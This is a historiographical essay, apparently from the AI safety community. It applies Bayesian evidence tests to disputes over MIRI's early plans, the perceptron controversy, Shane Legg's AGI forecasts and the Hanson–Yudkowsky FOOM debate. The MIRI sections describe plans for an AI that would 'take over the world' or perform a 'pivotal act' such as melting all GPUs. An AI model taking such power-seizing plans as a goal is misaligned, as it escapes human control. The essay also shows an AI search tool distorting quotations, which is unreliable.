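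Here *E* is the evidence, and *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the rival claims. The table uses invented numbers for a case in which the two claims start with even odds and one of them must be true.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if the rival is true | Probability of the claim if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
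| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

"Straw in the wind" evidence changes the odds of a claim only slightly. For example, MIRI's habit of hiring mathematicians slightly supports the view that it chose theory out of taste.

A hoop test can rule out a claim, but passing it does little to confirm the claim. BetterEvaluation, a website for people who assess public programmes, gives the example of checking that a cause came before its effect. Suppose someone claims that MIRI first defended theory in response to the launch of OpenAI. Soares published his defence in July 2015 and OpenAI launched that December, so the claim fails. If OpenAI had launched first, the claim would have passed the test but gained little support.

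A smoking gun is evidence that would be very unlikely to exist if the claim were false. One example would be a 2005 email in which a founder admitted to choosing mathematics because he enjoyed it. Failing to find such an email would be only weak evidence against the claim, because few people write them.

Doubly decisive evidence supports one explanation and nearly rules out the others. Full minutes of a meeting where MIRI's leaders compared theory with experiments and voted might qualify, but BetterEvaluation warns that evaluators rarely have evidence this strong.

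Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, argue that researchers should drop the four categories and estimate the probabilities directly, because evidence differs in strength by degree. Mahoney keeps the categories but makes the related point that a hoop test or a smoking gun becomes a straw in the wind when there is serious doubt about the evidence. An email that might be a forgery, or a post that its author might have edited, is therefore weak evidence, however striking its contents.

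Fairfield and Charman also insist on comparing a claim with specific rival claims. In their example, a suspect's glove is found at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence of guilt if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have taken the glove and planted it. The July 2015 post is weak evidence for a similar reason. MIRI would probably have published something like it whether theory was truly necessary, was preparation for building an AI, or was simply what its staff enjoyed, so the post does little to separate these explanations.

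Fairfield and Charman concede that assigning numbers in this kind of research is partly arbitrary. One of their remedies is for researchers to publish their likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting odds. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of a later book by the same two writers, passes on a colleague's answer to the objection that nobody knows the right numbers. The colleague argues that people who explain single cases have to make these judgments anyway, and that the arithmetic makes them visible. That seems right as long as nobody mistakes the numbers for measurements.

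### What silence can prove

Arguing from silence means inferring that a claim is false from the absence of a document that should exist if it were true. In this dispute, someone might argue that MIRI never gave up a plan, since nobody can find an announcement that it did.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 200 organizations abandoned a plan and the other 100 kept theirs. Suppose also that 60% of organizations that abandon a plan publicly retract it, that none retract a plan they still hold, and that a search finds 90% of existing retractions. Then 60 organizations published a retraction, and searches find 54 of these. Searches find nothing for the other 46 organizations that abandoned their plans, or for the 100 that kept them. An empty search therefore lowers the probability that an organization abandoned its plan from 50% to 46/146, or about 32%.

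Finding no retraction therefore lowers the probability that a plan was abandoned from 50% to about 32%. This is some evidence that the plan was kept, but far from proof. Searching harder would help little, because 40 of the 100 abandoned plans never had a retraction to find. Even a perfect search that found nothing would leave the probability at 29%.

The result depends much more on how often the organization announces such changes. If it retracts only 10 in 100 abandoned plans, an empty search leaves the probability that the plan was abandoned at 48%, so the search provides almost no evidence. If it retracts 95 in 100, the probability falls to about 13%.

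The best guide to that number is the organization's past behavior. MIRI has sometimes admitted failure in public, as in December 2020, when it reported that the research it had started in 2017 had largely failed. But in 2025 it told donors that it wanted to try unusual projects "without exhaustive justification of each one". An organization with that attitude may also end some projects without explanation, though a remark from 2025 is only weak evidence about its habits in 2013. People can also abandon a plan gradually, by mentioning it less and rewording their goals, and never reach a point where they would write a retraction.

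### Counting publications

Publication counts can test broad memories, such as Manheim's recollection that AI safety was once nearly all obscure mathematics. In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They used software to group the articles without predefined categories, and found a fast-growing field with several subfields developing at once.

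Theory tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, a researchers' discussion site closely linked to LessWrong, and applied work on arXiv, where scientists post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. Someone who followed only the forum would remember a more theoretical field than someone who followed only arXiv, even if both honestly reported what they had read. The forum was too large a part of the field to leave out. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers who answered called the forum their main place for sharing work.

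The counts need checking. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the summary that Kirchner and colleagues wrote for forum readers, describes an apparent fall in recent arXiv papers. The fall surprised them, and they traced it to a fault in their data and corrected the published dataset. A historian using the uncorrected graph might have tried to explain a decline that never happened. Kirchner and colleagues also found that a few people wrote a large share of the articles, so a rise in theory posts could mean that a few theorists were writing more. Their dataset drew on Larks's 2021 review, so the two are not independent sources.

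Publication counts can show roughly what people published, where and when. They are a poor measure of how people spent their time, since a short forum post and a paper that took two years each count once. Because MIRI published so little of its later work, a fall in its output after 2018 would not show that its staff had stopped doing theory. Counts also cannot show why people chose their subjects.

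### The book that was said to have killed neural networks

AI researchers have argued over a similar history before. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned by adjusting the strength of its connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, leading figures in the rival approach of programming computers to manipulate symbols, published *Perceptrons*. They proved that simple networks in which each unit received input from only a small part of a picture could not perform certain tasks, such as telling whether a drawn figure was all in one piece. According to the account that became standard, these proofs showed that neural networks had no future, and researchers stopped working on them.

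Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examined how that story arose. He argued that it owed much to the success of the symbolic approach, which had become an established field with its own funding and authorities. A history in which mathematics had ruled out the alternative helped to justify the field's position. The researchers themselves had considerable room to disagree about what the proofs meant.

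The order of events is a hoop test for the standard story's claim that Minsky and Papert's 1969 book caused groups to leave neural network research, because a cause must come before its effect. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, one of the main centres of neural network research, had largely moved to signal processing before the book came out. That counts against the book as the cause in Widrow's case, although Minsky and Papert's criticisms had circulated before 1969 and could have had some influence. Groups may also have left for different reasons. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) treats the end of the dispute separately for Widrow's group, a group at the research institute SRI, and Rosenblatt.

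Olazaran points out that people rewrote the official history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. They interpreted the theorems in Minsky and Papert's book differently because researchers could now train larger networks than the ones the pair had analysed. People may be reinterpreting MIRI's theorems in a similar way now that language models have succeeded. Olazaran also wrote after the revival, knowing how it had turned out, and someone writing in 1975 might have found the standard version more convincing.

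### What only participants can supply

Papert gave his own account after the revival, and he did not claim to be neutral. Papert (1988) complained that the standard history had cast him in a "romantic story" about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. But he also conceded that some hostility lay behind the work on *Perceptrons*, which nobody could have learned from the proofs. The admission is easier to believe because it reflects badly on him, but he made it nearly twenty years after the book came out.

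Participants can supply motives like this and report conversations that nobody wrote down at the time, such as the one beside Yudkowsky's conference poster. They can also explain things about the documents that an outsider with a complete archive could get wrong, such as whether a mission statement was a serious plan or a slogan, whether a forum post was a joke, and which of two research agendas the staff actually followed.

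Testimony is most useful when it can lead researchers to a record from the time. Wei Dai remembers arguing against the Singularity Institute's plan as early as 2004, and anyone can look for those arguments in the mailing list archives. Olazaran interviewed some participants in the perceptron dispute and wrote to others, and he could compare their answers with what they had published at the time.

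Good witnesses also say what they could not have noticed. One participant in the 2025 argument over MIRI's plan warned that he had few "mental hooks" for remembering the strategy, because he had arrived relatively late, when much of it was already fixed, and had not thought much about it at first. His failure to recall a change of plan is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

When a memory conflicts with a document over a date or wording, the document is nearly always more reliable. But for motives, a frank recollection from someone with nothing to gain may be better evidence than a fundraising post, even ten years later.

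## Did MIRI plan to build the AI itself, and until when?

In late 2025 Wei Dai wrote in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that around 2013 MIRI planned a Friendly AI that would "take over the world" to reduce "x-risks" (risks to humanity's survival). Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. After talking to Habryka and to Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, Wei Dai changed the description to a "world-altering Friendly AI". He kept his main claim that a small team at MIRI meant to build a machine powerful enough to reshape the world.

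Habryka had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years, and he remembered a different plan, which was to make technical progress on alignment, create a public field of research, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the important decisions about AI. His account excluded the four or five years when MIRI kept its research confidential, which he understood much less well. After rereading the old discussions that Wei Dai had linked to, he was more convinced that some people had argued for going ahead and building the AI. But he still would not accept as common knowledge that MIRI had planned to take over the world. He saw an enormous difference between trying to do that and advising whoever builds very powerful AI on how to use it.

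The argument resumed in August 2026 under Richard Ngo's history of the field. Wei Dai complained that Ngo had criticized Karnofsky's mistakes but left out MIRI's. Dai wrote that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding an attempt to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team "and potentially just 1 philosopher". Ngo asked for a source showing that MIRI was still planning this in 2016.

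Wei Dai gave three reasons. MIRI had stated the plan around 2013, he could not remember or find a clear retraction until much later, and Taylor had told him some time after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most of the thinking people can. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving to a more limited kind of AI, or had already largely done so, but did not think this affected his point much.

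None of these is a document from 2016. The missing retraction is weak evidence unless MIRI reliably announced when it dropped a plan. Wei Dai reported Taylor's remark from memory, and Taylor's own comments in 2025 were more guarded. She remembered people at MIRI discussing what a powerful AI could do to make the world safe, but said it was unclear how far MIRI meant to do this itself. The doubters had no document from 2016 either. One cited an interview in which Yudkowsky said he "did [his] crying in 2015", and took this to mean he had already lost hope by the time of the supposed plan.

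### The mission on paper

MIRI's formal mission changed three times in its first thirteen years. The wording in this table, and that of most MIRI documents discussed below, comes from the report that a participant in the 2025 argument got from Perplexity, an AI search service.

| Year | Mission |
|---|---|
| 2000 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007 | "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" |
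| 2010 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and otherwise to improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
| 2013 | To do research, raise awareness, advise, and "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals" |

The founders clearly set out to build an AI. MIRI says the same in its own history, published in January 2024, but adds that they assumed until its change of focus around 2003 that greater intelligence brings greater morality. MIRI probably simplified a more gradual change of mind. If the founders had relied entirely on that assumption, they would have had little reason to put "Friendly" in the mission in 2000, and Yudkowsky little reason to write *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001.

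Yudkowsky stated the plan most plainly in the video that was online by 2011 and may be older. He said that as a research fellow he was supposed to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. The Singularity Institute existed, he said, because somebody had to do it, and "'Someone' is us." He would have been very unlikely to say this if he only meant to advise other people's projects. The video is therefore nearly conclusive evidence of the plan for the period before 2011, though it doesn't show that anyone had begun to build.

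MIRI's 2011 strategic plan is harder to interpret. Its three parts were to solve open problems in the theory of Friendly AI, attract people and money, and run the organization better. MIRI would have needed all three whether it meant to build an AI later or had given up on building one and wanted to do research.

In April 2013 MIRI announced that it would now do only research, where it had once also taught courses in clear thinking and run an annual conference. A new organization, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over the courses, and Singularity University had acquired the conference, the Singularity Summit. After consulting more than twenty advisers, MIRI decided to put less effort into outreach and to shift its research priorities to "Friendly AI math research". April 2013 is the best date for when mathematics became MIRI's main work.

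The bylaws changed in the same year. In a post that June, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the new mission statement was a compromise between him and Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would never need to build a Friendly AI itself, but he thought he had to stay open to the possibility. He also wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about a Friendly AI being created by MIRI in particular, "or at least, a functional equivalent". Taylor found this passage in 2025, and Wei Dai cites it in his post.

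Muehlhauser's post is the strongest single document in the dispute because he wrote it at the time, knew what both leaders thought, and had no obvious reason to invent a disagreement with his co-author. It also shows why there is no simple answer to what "MIRI" planned, since in 2013 the two people who set its mission wanted different things. Wei Dai suggested something similar about Habryka's memories, that people at MIRI had different intentions and that Yudkowsky was both the most eager to help build a world-altering AI and the most influential.

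Wei Dai also criticized the plan at the time. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, from August 2013, he asked how a future Friendly AI team could be justified in thinking it had complete and correct answers to a wide range of philosophical problems, given how earlier attempts at such problems had gone. So he did not invent the plan in hindsight. But he recalls that Yudkowsky didn't respond to many of his posts, and a critic's description of a plan is weaker evidence than the planner's own, even if the planner does not dispute it.

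### What Yudkowsky told Karnofsky

In October 2013, Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, along with Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, two researchers who shared his doubts about MIRI's strategy. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). One of Karnofsky's main questions was whether MIRI should think mainly about building its own Friendly AI, perhaps with another organization, rather than producing research that anyone could use.

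Yudkowsky had already said that he never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with results that would make its AI safe. He said the work did not necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but it would have to happen in a project that had, from the beginning, cared far more about safety than anyone in AI did then. So he was open to someone other than MIRI building the AI, but had largely given up on helping an ordinary AI company.

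Muehlhauser himself asked how a team at a nonprofit could build a safe AI before the rest of the world built an unsafe one, and called this "quite a reasonable objection". Yudkowsky replied that he didn't really think in those terms, and that he saw a problem and tried to direct resources towards it. He sounds more like someone who thought nobody else was going to solve the problem than someone with a timetable for building an AI.

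Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for one small team and wanted it to become an academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would find this much more attractive if he could imagine how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without anyone having learned to build an AGI five years earlier. He estimated that only about 10% of the work was giving the AI the right goals, and that the other 90% was building the rest of it so that those goals survived as the AI improved itself. Muehlhauser warned that others could use knowledge from that 90% to build an AGI. This was an argument for a small, secretive project, even if MIRI did not run it.

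Wei Dai's revised wording fairly describes what Yudkowsky wanted in 2013, if "MIRI" includes a similar group that MIRI might join or inspire. These records don't support all of Dai's original wording.

### From governing the future to a single task

MIRI also changed its mind about what the AI would do. Early on, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Such an AI would go on shaping the world indefinitely, so people called it a sovereign.

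A task AI, by contrast, would pursue limited goals its makers gave it. They would use it for a "pivotal act", a single intervention large enough to prevent anyone from destroying the world with AI, and people could then take their time over everything else. Taylor remembered colleagues discussing whether an AI could melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, they told her the act had to be much bigger.

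Anyone who controlled a task AI would still hold enormous power, at least for a while. In 2025 Habryka and Taylor disagreed about how much "pivotal act" implied. Habryka uses the phrase for any action that would change the situation enough, including an international ban on AI. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's wiki article on the term gave no example of taking over the world. Taylor replied that when she was at MIRI, people there thought a pivotal act required an AGI. If she is right, someone who learned the phrase recently could read MIRI's older plans as milder than they were.

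The 2013 transcript helps date the change. Yudkowsky said that CEV was "already off to the side, because it's too difficult to do right now". He then imagined designers who roughly understood CEV but didn't trust themselves to get it right the first time. They might build a weaker AI that kept people involved in its decisions. He said they should use any power it gave them to get "out of that state", not to immediately optimize the galaxy. This is close to the idea of a pivotal act, and it came two years before the earliest known date for his page on task AI.

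Yudkowsky had an idea of how to use limited power, but he still seems to have doubted that anyone could easily build an AI that stayed limited. Karnofsky had proposed an AI that would only suggest plans, much as Google Maps suggests routes. Yudkowsky thought that wanting such an AI to plan without being a sovereign was "kind of wanting it to be both blue and not blue".

By June 2015 he had started the wiki page on task AI, although some of its wording may date from March 2017. In November 2017 MIRI described the idea in a fundraising post. MIRI wanted someone to build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities needed to end the period in which AI could cause human extinction. "Task-based AGI systems" would help develop the technology to end that period.

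One participant in the 2025 argument, whom Perplexity's report identifies as Eli Tyre, remembered an intentional switch "around 2016 (though I'm not confident in the date)". The documents are consistent with 2016, but also with 2014 and 2015. Yudkowsky had part of the idea in 2013 and had named it by mid-2015, and MIRI publicly adopted it in 2017. People who joined the discussion at different points could honestly remember different dates, or no change at all. One researcher who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2015 remembered sovereign AI mainly as a good test case for thought experiments, and dated the original plan to build one to "2004 +/- 3 years".

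### What was still standing in 2016

The documents from 2013 and 2017 are the best available evidence for the year Ngo asked about. In the 2017 post, MIRI called for a "strategically adequate" project, one that had strong security, could keep its research private and was committed to the common good. MIRI did not claim that it would be that project, but it was hiring software engineers to try out ideas in code, which fits what Wei Dai remembers Taylor telling him about recruitment.

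MIRI said in 2018 that this work was a search for new foundations for AI that people could understand and align from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Recruits might well have called this a push towards AGI, though MIRI could equally have called it research that another project might use one day.

So in 2016 MIRI's leaders probably still expected a small, closed project to build the first safe AI, and thought MIRI might be part of it. I put less weight on Wei Dai's claim about what a larger grant would have paid for. Ngo argued that the first step of MIRI's plan was to solve agent foundations, so the plan could fail without doing much harm. If the mathematics did not work out, MIRI would have nothing to build. Wei Dai worried about what would happen if it did work out, but even by his account a grant in 2016 would have gone first to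 theory.

The end of the plan is easier to date, although MIRI retreated in steps rather than in a single retraction, beginning with the words "as necessary" in 2013. In December 2020, MIRI reported that its 2017 research had largely failed and that it was looking for a new strategy. According to its 2024 history, MIRI decided in 2023 to put policy and communications ahead of research, and to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Both documents support Wei Dai's view that MIRI gave up mainly because the technical problem proved so hard, although MIRI also wrote in 2024 that research would probably run out of time.

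The 2024 history agrees well with the older documents on MIRI's activities, as opposed to its founders' motives. It describes several years of community building up to 2012, work on agent foundations from 2013, and more engineering from 2017.

### The quotations in Perplexity's report

The participant who used Perplexity thought the result "seems pretty good". He concluded that Yudkowsky had very likely moved from sovereign AI to task AI in 2014 or 2015. The date is reasonable, but some of the quotations in Perplexity's report make MIRI's plan to build the AI itself look firmer than it was.

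The clearest example comes from the conversation with Karnofsky. Perplexity joined two of Yudkowsky's answers into one quotation, separated only by an ellipsis. The first included "just go do it", and the second included the remark about MIRI's basement, to which Perplexity added the word "So". Perplexity also left out the line right after "just go do it", about gathering people to map the theoretical problems. Without that line, Yudkowsky seems to be talking only about building a machine.

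Near the end of the report, Perplexity altered the phrase again to describe the community MIRI was gathering as people who would just go and do it. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky called them "a community of people who do research work".

Perplexity made similar changes when describing the video. It correctly quoted Yudkowsky describing his own job, but its summary presented the same words as the Institute's mission. It also turned a video "first hosted in 2011" into his "2011 statements", though the video may be older.

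Perplexity also claimed that Wei Dai was proposing embryo selection and a delay to AI as early as 2004. The 2004 message he quotes in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* is much vaguer. In it he suggested publicizing the dangers of unsafe AI and planning ways to increase human intelligence once the technology existed.

Yudkowsky was already using the term "sovereign" in October 2013, before Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was published in July 2014. Perplexity's report suggested that the book gave MIRI the vocabulary to distinguish a sovereign from a more limited AI, and used this to explain the change to task AI. In the same October 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser mentioned that he was starting a reading group for a nearly complete draft of the book. Bostrom may well have influenced MIRI, but we can't date that influence from the book's publication.

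Perplexity's report listed Wei Dai's 2025 post among its evidence that the 2013 plan existed, so it is a poor way to check whether Wei Dai was right. Muehlhauser's post and the video are better evidence, and neither depends on anyone's memory in 2025.

### Did the plan lead to the theory?

MIRI's mission to build an AI was plainest between 2000 and 2006, but MIRI made mathematics its main work only in 2013, the year it made building conditional. Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that for most of its history MIRI had been busy with strategy research, community-building and rationality training. These dates do not fit well with the idea that MIRI chose mathematics because it meant to build an AI, since one might then expect it to have done the most mathematics when it was most determined to build.

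But the timing is only slight evidence against the plan as a cause. A small group that hopes to build an AI needs money and talented people before it can concentrate on research. By 2013 other organizations had also taken over much of MIRI's earlier work.

The disagreement between MIRI's two leaders is more informative. Yudkowsky leaned towards building an AI and Muehlhauser hoped to avoid it, but both wanted MIRI to do mathematics. Muehlhauser told Karnofsky why he had changed his mind about research at the start of 2013. He thought that nobody else would make technical progress on the problem, and that technical work attracted cleverer people and more academic interest than strategy research did. He also expected to learn some things about strategy only by trying to build the systems, but most of his reasons would have applied even if MIRI never built anything. Karnofsky was a possible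 funder who disliked the building plan, so Muehlhauser had a motive to play it down, but he had publicly said much the same about building four months earlier.

Yudkowsky's reasons depended more on the plan. He thought that designers had to make an AI safe from the ground up, and he was "much gloomier" about adding safety to an existing system. Anyone who believed this would want theory first, no matter who built the AI. But he also had little hope that an ordinary AI project would use the results. He thought the theory was worth doing because some careful group, at MIRI or elsewhere, would one day start from scratch and need it.

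This helps to explain which theory MIRI worked on. Yudkowsky did not object to learning systems as such. When Amodei asked whether he would put a statistical vision system into a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky said he was basically happy to, if people understood the algorithm and it made no policy decisions. He worried about the parts that chose the AI's actions and rewrote its own code, because a mistake there could permanently change its goals. Researchers who expected to choose the design could work on those parts in the abstract and leave vision to Google. They would have had more reason to study the systems Google was making if they had expected Google to build the whole AI.

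MIRI's work became less purely mathematical in 2017, when its published strategy came closest to describing an AI that someone should build. It kept its agent foundations research but hired engineers to test new ideas in code. One would expect this change if theory was the first stage of a building project, but it also shows that MIRI could want to build an AI without working only on mathematics. The plan to build an AI probably influenced Yudkowsky's decision to work on theory and which problems he picked, but Muehlhauser's support for the same work shows that people at MIRI could choose theory without wanting to build the AI.

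## Could early researchers have foreseen deep learning?

If MIRI's theorists prepared for the wrong kind of machine, it matters whether anyone could have known better. Some participants now say that before about 2015 nobody could have known that neural networks would lead towards general AI, while some critics say that the theorists ignored plain signs. Both may be wrong, since a few people could have expected deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) to succeed even though most informed people had good reason to doubt it.

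### Yudkowsky on neural networks

The idea that neural networks would become generally intelligent is much older than 2015. In September 1998, Emmanuel Charpentier told a mailing list that artificial networks were so simple, yet so effective at some tasks, that one could "easily predict the emergence of many more features", such as memory, analogy and imagination. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Classical AI vs. connectionism* by describing two camps. Classical AI treated thought as manipulating symbols by rules, while connectionists held that nobody could program intelligence explicitly. So Yudkowsky had heard a case for neural networks ten years before he made the remarks that critics now quote.

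Most of those remarks come from a 2008 blog post. Yudkowsky complained there that people outside the field kept presenting neural networks as a revolutionary new idea, when the networks too had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years. When someone posting as Marvin Minsky objected to his account of *Perceptrons*, Yudkowsky answered that he was "no fan of neurons".

His defenders say he was mocking the marketing and the argument that a program will be intelligent because it resembles the brain in one respect. His critics say he was also mocking the hope that neural networks would work. One critic suggested comparing how likely he would have been to write each remark if he expected them to work with how likely if he didn't. That test favors the critics, because someone who expected neural networks to succeed would probably not have said he was no fan of them. But he didn't say they couldn't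 succeed, whereas he wrote in the same post that logic-based AI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. He also wrote that neural networks' 30 years of failure did not by themselves justify any conclusion.

A more recent defence is that he mainly objected to neural networks as black boxes that nobody could make safe. The 2008 post is poor evidence for this, since he called a neural network "more analyzable" than the logical systems of the day. Another post, from 7 December 2008, fits better. According to *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he argued there that people need to truly understand what they are trying to make if they want to make progress. But this was a claim about what would work, not what would be safe, and it has held up poorly. When LessWrong members later reread the post, one objected that machine learning routinely produced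 algorithms that outperformed other methods even though nobody understood them.

Yudkowsky also used the history of neural networks to argue against delaying theoretical work. Backpropagation, the standard way to train them, works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce it. He thought the idea so obvious in retrospect that, if he hadn't known the history, he would have guessed researchers took between five minutes and three days to think of it. By his count, they took seventeen years. He concluded that people who expected AI in 30 years had no excuse for putting off the theory of Friendly AI. His argument doesn't depend on which method eventually produces AI.

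The evidence is thinner for the years after 2012, when deep learning began to win contests. One LessWrong member remembers a Facebook discussion from between 2014 and 2017 in which Yudkowsky said the success of deep learning was evidence in its favour, but that he still didn't think neural networks were the royal road to general AI. The member could not find the discussion again. The memory fits the 2008 posts, but it is too vague to date a change of mind.

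### What Shane Legg predicted

Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, is the best-documented exception to the claim that nobody knew. He reviewed his predictions on his blog every year. His December 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), discussed the growth of computing power and what he had been learning about neuroscience. Fernhout (2009) quoted its main forecast a day later in a mailing-list message with the same title. Legg had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for the past ten years, and he now put the most likely year at about 2025 and the average at 2028. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) recorded his 90% interval, from 2018 to 2036. These copies from the time show that Legg didn't improve the forecast afterwards.

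He also shared it publicly. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, describes a talk Legg gave to about 50 people in London that October, which ended with a scenario for the early 2020s.

In 2011 a LessWrong member emailed questions about AI to several experts and published their answers. Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, provided that no catastrophe halted progress. That December he wrote that his forecast was unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of later dates) with a peak at 2025 and a mean of 2028. If the curve starts at the date of the post, it reaches 90% in about 2036, rather than the 2050 he gave in his emailed answers. Legg's central date was steady for years, but his estimates of how late AGI might come varied much more.

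Legg also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and would solve simple new problems. Some readers think DeepMind met this description in 2022 with Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images and control a robot arm. If so, his date was two or three years too early, but he was right that one system would learn most of these abilities.

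Legg's reasons have held up less well. One LessWrong commenter who was following neural networks in 2008 says Legg relied partly on the growth of computing power, which did drive progress, and partly on discoveries about the brain. DeepMind has since dropped most of the research those discoveries inspired, and they contributed little to today's language models.

Most of Legg's peers expected something else. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarizes the views of people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their median date for a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test, which requires passing for human in conversation, was 2040. A strong majority thought that "integrative designs", which combine several methods, were more likely to lead to human-level AI than any narrow technical approach. These people were interested enough in AGI to attend a conference about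 it, so a researcher who asked around in 2009 would not have concluded that neural networks were the obvious choice.

People already misremember the 2011 interviews. In a later post, a LessWrong writer recalled that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network pioneer, was the only expert interviewed who thought AI might arrive in our lifetime. But Legg, interviewed in the same series, gave even odds that it would arrive by 2028. The writer also credited Legg's early forecast to Jan Leike at first, and someone repeated the wrong name in a reply before the writer noticed the mistake.

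When Legg was asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, he saw a "chicken and egg issue". He said some theoretical questions were worth studying, but any abstract analysis would be very shaky until people had a concrete understanding of how AGI would work. A reader objected that people can study a range of designs, and check which are safe, without trying to build one. Legg's doubts are unlikely to have come from a dislike of theory, since his own doctoral thesis was a theoretical work on superintelligent machines.

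### Scoring a debate fifteen years later

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about what they called "FOOM". Yudkowsky expected that an AI would at some point improve itself so quickly that it would become far more intelligent than anything else within weeks or hours. Hanson expected many AIs, firms and people to improve together. They debated again in person in 2011, and MIRI published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

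Yudkowsky and Hanson have each since had admirers who say that events proved him right. To check, 1a3orn (2023), in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, searched the roughly 700-page book of their debate for predictions that had since been tested. Using a single book made it harder to cherry-pick either man's best or worst remarks. For each prediction, 1a3orn asked which man's view would have made the outcome more surprising.

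Cyc, which Hanson thought promising, is a project to build an AI by entering millions of facts about the world by hand. A whole-brain emulation would be a computer simulation of a scanned human brain.

| Yudkowsky's position, as 1a3orn put it | Who did better, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before whole-brain emulations | Yudkowsky, slightly |
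| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improving one AI project won't help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| Human knowledge matters little compared with the right architecture | Unclear |
| Simple architectures will generalize very well | Yudkowsky probably never claimed this |

Overall, 1a3orn gave Hanson a slight lead. Several of the verdicts, including the one in the third row, depend on how one reads loosely worded sentences from 2008. Yudkowsky had written that if two AIs learned about apples separately, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". 1a3orn called Hanson the clear winner on this point, because most researchers had settled on one kind of neural network, the transformer, and could adapt a language model to handle images or merge two related image generators by averaging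 their connection strengths.

One reader replying to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* was surprised by this verdict and would have given the point to Yudkowsky, because two language models could hardly learn from each other except by training on each other's output. Another agreed, because companies mostly retrained their systems without reusing anything. A third cited research on merging language models, but conceded that the method works only for models that began their training together. Everyone in this exchange knew the same facts about AI in 2023, but they disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had meant engineers reusing parts of a model or two separately trained AIs swapping knowledge, which nobody had needed to ask him in 2008, when neither was possible.

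The last row has a similar problem. In the debate, Yudkowsky said that perhaps ten important insights, or only one or two, separated the AI of the time from human-level AI. Hanson expected thousands of small improvements. If Yudkowsky was describing how the work would proceed, 1a3orn thought Hanson was right, since Sam Altman had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. If he meant that the finished system would be simple, 1a3orn thought Yudkowsky was right, because GPT-3 was mostly one large transformer. But a machine can be based on a few insights and still be complicated, as in 1a3orn's example of a rocket.

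Some replies disputed even the first reading. One commenter thought that GPT-4 was mainly GPT-3 with far more computing power, and bet that within two or three years someone would match it with very simple code and at most two new insights. Another member created a prediction market on this claim with a 2026 deadline. The deadline makes the prediction much easier to score than anything else in the debate, although someone still has to decide what counts as simple.

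Yudkowsky had by then claimed credit for something close to the second reading. He recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and said GPT-3 had confirmed his point. 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument. Yudkowsky may have made it in other words, or in a conversation the book leaves out, but it can't count as a prediction from the debate until someone finds it.

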